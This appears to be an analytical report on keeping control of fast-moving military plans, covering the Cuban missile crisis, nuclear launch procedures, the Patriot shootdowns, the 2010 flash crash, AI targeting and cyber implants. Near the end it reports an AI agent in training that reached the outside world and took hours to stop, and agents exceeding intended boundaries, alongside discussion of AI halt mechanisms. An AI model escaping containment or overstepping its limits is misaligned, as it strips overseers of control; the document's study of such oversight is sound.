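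Two other cases come closer to defiance. Kennedy had asked the State Department to talk to the Turkish government about removing the Jupiters. By 27 October the department had only consulted American ambassadors, because it preferred its own plan to replace the missiles much more slowly. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, agreed with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, not to put NATO forces on a higher alert. Macmillan, a veteran of the First World War, thought mobilization had sometimes caused war. Sagan found that the US Air Force commander in Europe nevertheless raised the readiness of his aircraft, as his superiors in the Air Force wished.

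These problems need different remedies. Someone had to notice the Vandenberg test beforehand, and a single order would then have been enough to stop it. In Europe, Norstad had already stated his wishes, so someone had to check what the Air Force did afterward.

### What better records and communications could have prevented

Suppose the White House had had a complete log of American military activity and could have sent a message to any unit instantly.

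| Failure | Would a complete log have helped? | Would instant messages have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| ExComm's belief on 24 October that Soviet ships were still approaching | Yes, if it included intelligence on their positions | Yes |
| Vandenberg test | Only if someone had compared the test schedule with the alert | Only after someone had noticed the test |
| Maultsby's flight | It would have listed the flight but not predicted the error | Perhaps, by correcting his course sooner |
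| Alert aircraft in Turkey | Yes, if someone had searched for weapons like the Jupiters | Only after someone had thought of them |
| Readiness of US aircraft in Europe | Yes, by showing what the Air Force had done | Only if the commander had obeyed |
| Savitsky's panic | No, because the danger was on a Soviet submarine | Yes, with a direct link to the captain |
| False alarm | Yes, if it marked the test tape as a test | Yes, if the operators had time to ask |

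Faster messages between the two governments might have helped most. A Soviet message took about ten hours to go through the telegraph office and the embassy, so on 27 October Khrushchev offered by radio to remove his missiles if the United States removed its missiles from Turkey. The broadcast was fast but public, which made it harder for Kennedy to negotiate quietly with the Turks. One of Khrushchev's staff later said nobody in Moscow had foreseen this difficulty.

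Records can also be wrong. Dobbs found that the official history of Maultsby's unit called his mission "100 percent successful" and left out his 1,000-mile detour.

Even an accurate log would have been too long for the ExComm to review. On 26 October its members spent about five minutes discussing an American spy ship close to Cuba, and McNamara recommended moving it farther out. Kennedy wanted this kind of supervision. Dobbs mentions 43 hours of White House tapes from the crisis. In that time the ExComm could have discussed 516 activities for five minutes each, but there were about four times as many B-52 missions alone.

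Reviewing activities one at a time could also have missed the danger at Vandenberg, which came from combining a routine test with the routine arming of the other missiles during an alert. A hundred activities form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. Software could check them all quickly, but it would need a way to identify that a test from an armed base might look like an attack. An AI system might recognize this without a specific rule. If it flagged 2 percent of the pairs, however, leaders would have 99 warnings to discuss, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each.

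A simpler remedy would be for the president to suspend every missile test and every reconnaissance flight near the adversary's territory at the start of a crisis, then restore the ones that someone could justify. This would probably have stopped the Vandenberg test and Maultsby's flight even if no one at the White House knew about either. It would not have prevented the encounter with B-59, because tracking Soviet submarines was part of the operation Kennedy had ordered.

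## Nuclear war plans and launch procedures

A year before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy in effect had only one prepared option for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and its allies. This was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), the first plan to combine the nuclear forces of the whole US military. By the time of the crisis, he could have chosen among five prepared attacks.

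### How planners built SIOP-62

By 1960 Strategic Air Command and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each had their own nuclear strike plans. The plans often had the same targets, and aircraft from one command could have flown into another's explosions. President Eisenhower approved a target list that mixed military sites with cities, and General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, led a joint staff in Omaha that turned the list into a single plan.

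According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets and chose 3,729. Many were close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. The planners then assigned weapons to each point until at least one was likely enough to arrive. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, Burr (2007) describes the last step, which was to prepare a timing sheet for each bomber and missile to keep them from destroying one another.

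Much of the plan's size came from the rule for assigning weapons to targets. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that planners wanted a 95 percent chance that at least one weapon would reach each target that directly threatened the United States. The economist Carl Kaysen, then a White House aide, put the average chance that a weapon would reach its target at 56.8 percent. If weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* arrives is 1 − 0.432ⁿ, or 81 percent for two weapons, 92 percent for three and 97 percent for four. At the average rate, each target that directly threatened the United States would need four weapons, and about 2.3 of them would get through on average.

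The full force had 3,267 weapons, about three for each aiming point. The Joint Chiefs estimated that it would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. Unredacted blames the toll on the planners' standard operating procedures and puts it at 108 million out of 217 million, which is closer to 50 percent. Another 104 million people would die in China. Even if the United States struck first, the Joint Chiefs expected severe damage to only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

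### Fourteen options, one plan

SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. Option 1 would have launched the 1,004 bombers and missiles always on alert, and Option 14 would have launched everything. The president could also spare most targets in Eastern Europe or order the forces not to attack cities directly.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Kennedy against leaving out any part of the plan because it was "designed for execution as a whole." Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to destroy air defenses along their routes, and any aircraft held back might not survive on the ground. Once the order was given, nobody could quickly rework the plan for different circumstances. The chiefs also doubted that the Soviets could recognize an attack that spared cities, since so many military targets were near cities.

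Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, listed several causes of this rigidity. Military planners expected the Soviets to attack American cities whatever the United States did, so they saw no reason for restraint. They also feared that a surprise attack would cut communications and leave surviving crews unsure which plan to follow. A single plan would remove that uncertainty. This was a serious argument for having few options, and it weakened only as communications improved.

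### What civilians learned in 1961

Eisenhower had approved the mix of targets before he saw the finished plan. According to the National Security Archive, he reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. Under the plan, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would receive three weapons, each four times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945.

The Kennedy administration learned the details during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviets were threatening Western access to the city. American plans called for sending ground troops to reopen the route, then for larger operations if that failed. On 5 September Kaysen asked whether SIOP-62 was an appropriate next step if three divisions were defeated. He sketched a surprise raid instead, in which 41 bombers would reach 88 aiming points and kill fewer than a million people. He admitted that the raid might fail, and that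 even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million.

Kennedy received his formal briefing on 13 September. Sagan (1987) published its text in *SIOP-62*, and the briefing is still one of the best primary sources on a US nuclear war plan. Kaysen's raid would have given Kennedy more choice, but it was also more dangerous than SIOP-62 in that a president who would never order the deaths of 100 million people might be tempted by a plan expected to kill half a million.

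### Nearly twenty years of asking for smaller options

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962 with five main options. Planners could also leave out certain forces or targets, and there were as many as 4,000 courses of action, according to the official history. But planners still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, and Burr concludes that Kennedy and McNamara did not get the flexibility they thought they needed. After briefing Kennedy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested keeping the briefing book in the chiefs' own war room when the president was not using it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

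President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had the same complaint in 1969. Kissinger wanted options small enough to send a political signal. In March 1970 he flew to Omaha for a briefing, and the head of Strategic Air Command later reported that his officers had deliberately avoided certain aspects of the plan. By 1971 the smallest of the plan's five options used about 3,200 weapons and the largest about 4,200, according to *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005).

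The Joint Chiefs objected that a small strike would leave the Soviets able to destroy American forces needed for the larger options. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* describes how Nixon finally ordered limited options in January 1974, but the 1976 plan still consisted mainly of large strikes. Small options, of 2 to 120 weapons, came in the following years.

Slow staff work was only part of the problem, since the staff had prepared SIOP-63 in just eight months. Many officers thought limited options were dangerous, and civilian analysts also told Kissinger that nobody could predict how Moscow would respond to one. A smaller strike is hardly more usable if it may still lead to the larger war. Less laborious planning could have produced the options sooner, but it would not have answered that objection.

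The president's current options are in the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too complicated to use in a hurry, so planners reduced it to a simple list that one former aide compared to a breakfast menu. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that Strategic Command can also design a new strike during a crisis if it involves only a few weapons. Strategic Command would not have time to prepare a new strike with hundreds of weapons, partly because lawyers and several staffs have to review it.

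### From warning to launch

The fullest public accounts of the launch procedure include Knight-Boyle's report and Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a critic of the system. If the United States detected an apparent missile attack, the steps would be roughly these:

1. *Warning.* Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately. Warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to make a preliminary assessment. Ground radars can pick up intercontinental missiles about ten minutes after launch.
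2. *Conference.* Officers connect the president to senior advisers, some of whom may not join in time. The head of Strategic Command explains the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds.
3. *Decision.* The president can choose a prepared option, ask for a different one or wait. Nobody else has to agree.
4. *Order.* A Pentagon command center confirms the president's identity with a code and sends the crews a short encrypted order. This takes a minute or two.
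5. *Execution.* The crews check that the order is authentic and launch. Land-based missiles could leave within five minutes of the president's decision, and the first submarine missiles after about 15.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from the other side of the world, or 15 from a submarine closer by. In the shorter case, assessment takes three minutes and launching takes five, which leaves seven minutes to find the president, explain the situation and get a decision. Blair estimated that the decision itself would have to be made in six minutes or less in some cases.

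A president who wanted to strike first would have no such deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would ask why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Blair was less confident, because the Pentagon sends the order directly to the launch crews. Refusal by launch crews would probably not stop a strike either, because any two of the five crews that control each group of 50 land-based missiles can launch the whole group.

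### Bombers can turn back, at a price

Under SIOP-62, commanders could send bombers into the air before anyone had decided to go to war. The crews would fly to a control line and go no farther without another order. A bomber launch therefore remained reversible for hours, while a missile launch is irreversible because nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

Kaysen calculated how a recall would affect the force's ability to attack. The first bombers took about six hours to reach the line, and after returning to base they would need about eight hours before they could take off again. If the recall came at the last moment, more than half the bombers and missiles in the plan would already have left or be on their way back. Those still at their bases might have the wrong targets, because planners had chosen their targets assuming the first wave had already attacked.

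Kaysen worried that officials would refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker during a crisis. The bombers could turn back, but leaders might let them continue to avoid that weakness.

American bombers no longer carry nuclear weapons in peacetime. According to Blair, crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them, and the flight to the edge of enemy territory takes about eight more. Bombers therefore give a president far more time to reconsider than missiles do, but they are easy to destroy on the ground.

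### Does the procedure push presidents to launch?

Blair credited the procedure with keeping the decision out of military hands and allowing a response before the command system was destroyed, but he argued that it also pushed a president toward launching quickly. Everyone follows a checklist and expects a nuclear response, and officers press the president to authorize one before the enemy's warheads land, which Blair called "jamming" the president. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning, but Blair found that exercises still rehearsed the same rushed decision.

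Defenders of the current arrangements reply that US nuclear forces can survive an attack and that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains. They also see the ability to launch quickly as a deterrent, because an enemy has less reason to attack missile silos that may be empty by the time its warheads arrive.

Blair argued that presidents would be under pressure to launch on warning, so the lack of a formal requirement to do so does not refute him. The survival of submarines is a stronger objection, but it also weakens the case for speed. If submarines can retaliate days later, the missiles in silos do not have to be launched within minutes. The ability of a president, or a successor, to send orders after an attack matters more. Blair thought the communications were acutely vulnerable, and he wanted to fix them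 and scrap the silo-based missiles so that a president could safely wait. Without those changes, both waiting and launching on warning are dangerous.

### Orders given in advance

Leaders can also protect their ability to retaliate by giving orders before an attack. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Every adviser at a meeting that October urged President Johnson to revise these orders, and he did. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons ended in 1992.

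The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. They could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Popular accounts often leave out these officers and describe Perimeter as a machine that would retaliate by itself.

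The Soviets tested the rockets successfully in 1984 and put the system into service in early 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed. Much less is certain about the exact conditions for launch, how much freedom the officers in the bunker had, and what has changed since. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

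Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait. That is plausible, and it means automation could relieve the pressure Blair described. But it would also add a new danger, because the system might mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack. The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone.

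### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning center received a computer alert that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass on the computer's finding to his superiors, but he told them the alarm was false. According to Hoffman, he did so because five missiles were too few for a real first strike, the satellite system was new, and he had no confirmation from other sources. Petrov later said he had not been sure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

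The claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the alert. But Burr notes that Soviet generals had long feared an American first strike, and Petrov's report kept them from having to judge the alert within minutes.

An officer woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski later told Blair that his main worry was how to convince a sleepy president that the attack was real. He was about to telephone Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. A person was in charge throughout, but the correction, rather than any doubt of his own, stopped Brzezinski from calling Carter.

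### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defense authorization act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. In June 2026 Admiral Correll repeated the promise on behalf of Strategic Command, but he also told DefenseScoop that AI was helping his staff to "accelerate decision loops".

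In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, President Trump and Xi apparently agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither government has explained how the newer agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

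Most of these promises cover only the decision itself or the steps that carry it out. The 2022 review also covers the information the president receives, which matters because AI could narrow the choice well before anyone gives an order.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days there would be about one real alarm and ten false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real would be about 9 percent. If AI reduced false alarms by 90 percent, that chance would rise to about 50 percent, but officers might still trust the system far more than they should. Nobody could check the 99 percent detection rate, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

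AI could also make two sources of warning less independent. The United States checks satellite data against radar data because the two systems work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, it could misread both for the same reason.

AI might help Strategic Command design a small strike in minutes instead of hours, and might match each type of attack to a recommended response. A president with six minutes and a 30-second briefing would probably consider only the first recommendation carefully, and the options might not include waiting. The president would not necessarily get the time that AI saved. Blair found that Strategic Command was already starting the procedure before it had confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile had left the ground, and that presidents were hearing about more ambiguous threats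 as a result.

Governments could extend their promises to cover these problems by requiring that one source of warning reach the president without AI interpretation, and that every briefing include the option of waiting and its risks. They could also put unannounced false alarms into exercises and count how often the person playing the president declines to launch. If that person almost never declined, having a human give the order would be little protection against a mistaken warning.

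## Stopping a plan that is already running

A president can recall a bomber for hours after takeoff, but not a missile after launch. Most military plans contain both reversible and irreversible steps, so a leader who wants to stop a plan has to know what kind of stop is still possible and how long it will take.

A halt or recall cannot undo some acts, and the first of these may come well before the fighting looks serious. If a patrol crosses a border and kills a man, recalling the patrol does not reverse the killing. A halt may still prevent a second attack.

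### The timing test

Suppose something happens that makes a plan a mistake, such as an offer from the enemy to withdraw. Leaders have to notice it, decide to stop and transmit the order, and the forces have to comply. Counting from the moment of the event, a halt works only if

notice + decide + transmit + comply < time left before the irreversible act

In 1914, Germany had 64 hours after the mobilization order to stop its attack on Liège. Van Evera estimates that during the July crisis, governments took roughly 6 to 18 hours to notice a military measure and a day or two to decide on a response. If a stop order then took two hours to reach the troops and they took four to comply, stopping the attack would have taken 36 to 72 hours. In the fastest case, Germany could have called it off in response to anything that happened in the first 28 hours after mobilization, but in the slowest, even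 an event at the moment of mobilization would have come eight hours too late. The Kaiser stopped the division at the Luxembourg border much faster because the news came straight to him and he decided immediately.

If a program takes one step a second and its twentieth step is irreversible, there is far less time to stop it. Someone who needs 10 seconds to notice a problem and 30 to decide will be 20 seconds late even if the order arrives instantly and the program stops at once, so better communications cannot help. The designers could have a second program detect the problem and decide whether to stop, or they could make the first one wait for a minute before step 20. The wait would give the person 40 seconds to spare without slowing the other 19 steps.

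### What gets in the way

Forces already in motion take time to obey an order to stop. A loaded train needs time to halt, and then it blocks the trains behind it. Communication failures delay the order or keep it from arriving. For example, the Soviet submarine captains of 1962 apparently never received the American notice about practice depth charges.

Unclear authority slows the decision to stop a plan, because an officer who is unsure whether he can order a stop will probably ask someone else first. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, while an army commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's air defense batteries, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

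A leader who is able to stop a plan may still be right not to, because stopping partway can leave forces exposed. Suppose ten divisions are crossing a river at a rate of one an hour, starting at six in the morning, with four enemy divisions near the far bank. If the crossing stops at eight, two divisions will face four with a river behind them. Stopping at six would have been safe, and by noon, with six divisions across, it would be fairly safe again. A recall at eight could be worse than a halt, since each unit that went back would leave the rest weaker. General Yanushkevich warned of a similar danger in 1914, that Germany might attack while Russia was halfway through a partial mobilization.

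Planners can reduce the danger of stopping a plan by choosing places where forces can wait before the exposed part begins. The control line for American bombers was one such place, though recalling them from it still left the force weaker for hours.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks objects in the sky by radar, classifies them by computer, and shoots down the ones that look hostile with missiles. Its main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered it a substantial success at this. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight.

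Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. According to FlightGlobal, they shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. In another incident, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, which then fired at the battery's radar.

The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that the plane's crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have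 reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The crew failed the timing test because they did not notice the mistake, and they had little chance of doing so. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all the allied aircraft used. A soldier did give the order to fire, but his main evidence was the computer's classification.

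If the classification had been right, waiting would have been dangerous, because an anti-radiation missile would have come closer to the battery every second. The US Army had therefore trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Defense Science Board, this largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but it suited Iraq poorly. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile the Patriots engaged.

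The error rate looks tiny or alarming depending on the denominator. Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but if the Patriots fired at nine missiles and those two aircraft, nearly a fifth of their targets were friendly.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. This would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down needed better information more than an extra manual step before firing.

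### A five-second pause in May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems acting faster than people can respond comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 9 percent during a 36-minute crash.

The crash centered on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) reports that at 2:32 p.m. someone placed an order to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, a program carried out the order at a rate tied to recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused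 flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 27,000 contracts changed hands among them within seconds. The extra volume made the selling program sell faster, a feedback loop that *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) calls dangerous.

At 2:45:28 the E-mini price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade. The exchange's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds, sooner than any person could have noticed the drop and decided to do so. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades, according to IFM (2011), a financial education institute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

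CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company was praising its own safeguard, but outside advisers to the regulators agreed that it worked. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that they also feared five seconds could be too short after major news. One crash cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since a rule triggered by a very fast fall will often take effect near the bottom anyway. Still, the price had been falling for 13 minutes and turned almost as soon as the pause ended, even though the original selling program kept running until 2:51.

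Many trading firms' own software also stopped trading that day, with much worse results. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* summarizes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that most participants' trading halted automatically because the sudden fall had broken their preset risk limits. Each firm protected itself, but its withdrawal left fewer buyers for everyone else, which probably deepened the fall. The exchange's pause applied to all E-mini traders at once, so waiting put none of them at a disadvantage.

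The pause covered only one market, however. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* attributes the crash partly to the New York Stock Exchange's failure to pause trading when CME did. Buyers for many individual shares disappeared around the time E-minis began to recover, and some valuable shares sold for a penny.

### Two automated forces

A financial exchange can pause trading for everyone for five seconds, but two hostile armies have no shared authority that can pause them both. If one side halts its software during a crisis, it has to wait while the other side can keep acting.

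The two sides' programs could also escalate together even when neither has a fault. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on records of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the previous three days. Yet in the simulations in *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were in the market. Both findings can be right, because programs behaving normally may together produce a crash. An army could test its own software for years without discovering such an interaction, since it cannot test against the enemy's software.

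In a simple model of escalation, each side's software answers every aircraft the other sends up with 1.2 of its own. Starting from a single aircraft, after ten replies by each side the latest reply is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 aircraft. If each side answered with 0.8 instead, the exchange would die out. It dies out whenever the product of the two rates is less than one, so rates of 1.2 and 0.7, with a product of 0.84, would also end it. One government can therefore prevent runaway escalation by itself, but it has to keep answering with less than the enemy sent, and its generals may object that this leaves their forces exposed.

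A delay before each reply can also, by itself, give leaders time to talk. If each side makes ten replies and every reply takes two seconds, the exchange lasts 40 seconds, too little time for one leader to telephone the other. If one side waits ten minutes before each of its replies, the exchange lasts about an hour and forty minutes, but the other side has a ten-minute lead at each step.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

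Speed can weaken human control even when people approve every strike. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. The system generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign moved at more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

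A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each can get more attention than that because many officers can work at once. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would need more than 100 checkers. Armies can therefore combine speed with careful checking if they add people as fast as they add targets, but one of the main reasons for using AI is to need fewer people.

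Even when targets are generated faster, a pilot may still be an hour from the target when a commander approves the strike, which leaves time to cancel it. But someone has to find a mistake first, and that becomes less likely as people spend less time on each target.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI targeting leaves less time to intervene. A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab had already raised doubts about the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer calls it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike alone does not show that speed was to blame,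 since an old mistake in a target list could have the same result at any speed.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. It would help to know how many approved strikes officers canceled, and how long before impact. If they almost never canceled one, either the first check was very reliable or nobody checked again after approval.

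The Pentagon wants to give commanders target options faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on an agent tool built for this purpose and on continuing concerns about how the military will govern such agents. The tool offers options but does not carry them out. However, when options arrive in seconds, a ten-minute human check becomes the slowest part of the process, and a commander under pressure may be tempted to shorten it.

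The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity to evaluate them has not kept up. A stop procedure that works with one model may fail with the next, so each replacement requires a new test.

### What a 35-second limit covers

The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) include a 35-second limit for halting a model's output in the company's research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* makes clear that the 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene, so the limit covers transmission and compliance but not the time taken to notice a problem or make the decision.

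Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident two months earlier. An alert came about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached the outside world, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If staff had decided to stop the run as soon as the alert was acknowledged, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the whole process would have taken about 16 minutes, including the 12 before the alert. The Patriot crew had one minute in all, so a 35-second halt would have left them 25 seconds to notice the mistake and decide.

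A halt of this kind also cannot take back a message a model has already sent or malware already running on someone else's computer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its agents have sometimes gone beyond their intended boundaries without being told to.

American politicians disagree about who should have the authority to shut down a dangerous AI system. According to Stan, one bill in Congress would give it to the secretary of homeland security, while another would leave it with the companies. Experts doubt that an off switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centers designed to keep working when one fails.

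### Stop conditions and expiry times

People are not very reliable at stopping a plan either. Moltke refused to sign the order confirming the halt at Luxembourg, and the crew at Vandenberg launched a test missile during the Cuban missile crisis because nobody had told them not to. Software can apply a limit the same way every time, unaffected by fatigue or career concerns.

A stop condition is a rule that halts a plan when something measurable happens, such as a drone leaving its assigned area or firing its fourth missile. Financial exchanges depend on such rules. *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (Gensler, 2010) describes price bands and maximum order sizes that computers enforce. The E-mini seller's program had no price limit or time limit, either of which might have stopped it well before 2:51.

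Permission to continue can be given an expiry time, so that it runs out unless someone renews it. Unlike a telegram ordering an army to stop, which has to arrive, an expiry time works even if every radio has failed. If a force needs new permission every ten minutes, leaders can stop it within ten minutes by withholding the next permission. The Vandenberg test would probably not have taken place if the alert had canceled all standing permissions and made crews ask for new ones.

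Short expiry times cause false halts, however. Suppose one renewal in 100 fails to get through, independently of the others. A force that needs a renewal every ten minutes needs 144 a day, and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.76

or 76 percent. If the force stops only after two failures in a row, the chance falls to between 1 and 2 percent, while the longest wait for a stop rises to 20 minutes. But an enemy who jams the radio makes many renewals fail together, and could halt the force just before attacking it.

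Reliability also does not help if the rule is wrong. The Patriot computer applied its criteria exactly as programmers had written them. Stop conditions work best when a sensor can check them. A sensor cannot check whether the enemy is ready to negotiate, so somebody still has to follow the diplomacy and be able to order a stop.

OpenAI's *Control Room* is designed to stop model output if the control system fails. This is sensible for a research project, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computer time. A missile battery that shut down whenever it lost contact would be defenseless when it was most likely to be under attack. Commanders could instead bar a battery without a full link to headquarters from firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles, but still let it fire at ballistic ones. In 2003 that rule would probably have saved the Tornado, at some risk to the battery, but not the F/A-18,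 which the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

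## Cyber operations planted in advance

A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's air defenses with a cyberattack usually has to break into the air-defense network long before a war. By the time a leader orders the attack, specialists have already carried out most of the plan inside the enemy's systems, and the enemy may not have noticed.

An implant is hidden software that a government places in an adversary's network for later use. People often run together three claims about implants:

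- An implant commits the government that placed it to an attack.
- Its owner cannot take it back.
- Its owner is under pressure to use it before the other side finds it.

Publicly known cases give little support to the claim about commitment. A government can usually withdraw an implant before triggering it, but not always afterward. Governments do face pressure to use implants early, though it is probably weaker than the pressure generals felt in 1914.

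### Why the preparation comes first

A damaging cyber attack depends on the details of one network, most of which attackers have to learn from inside it, whereas an army can build and test a missile at home and aim it at almost anything within range. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might affect a crisis between the United States and China, concludes that a government that waits for the crisis before preparing its attacks is almost certainly too late. Flooding a website with traffic takes little preparation, but it also does little harm.

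The United States and Israel reportedly used a program called Stuxnet to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Stuxnet followed months or years of spying on Iranian targets, and it would not have worked on North Korea's centrifuges.

Breaking into a network can take less time than preparing the attack that follows. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* traces the attack that blacked out part of western Ukraine in December 2015. After getting into the power companies' office computers, hackers working for Russia spent five months reaching the systems that control the electricity and another 14 months learning to operate them. The attack cut power to 230,000 people, and it was restored within six hours. An attack on Kyiv's grid a year later took 31 months to prepare and caused a 75-minute outage.

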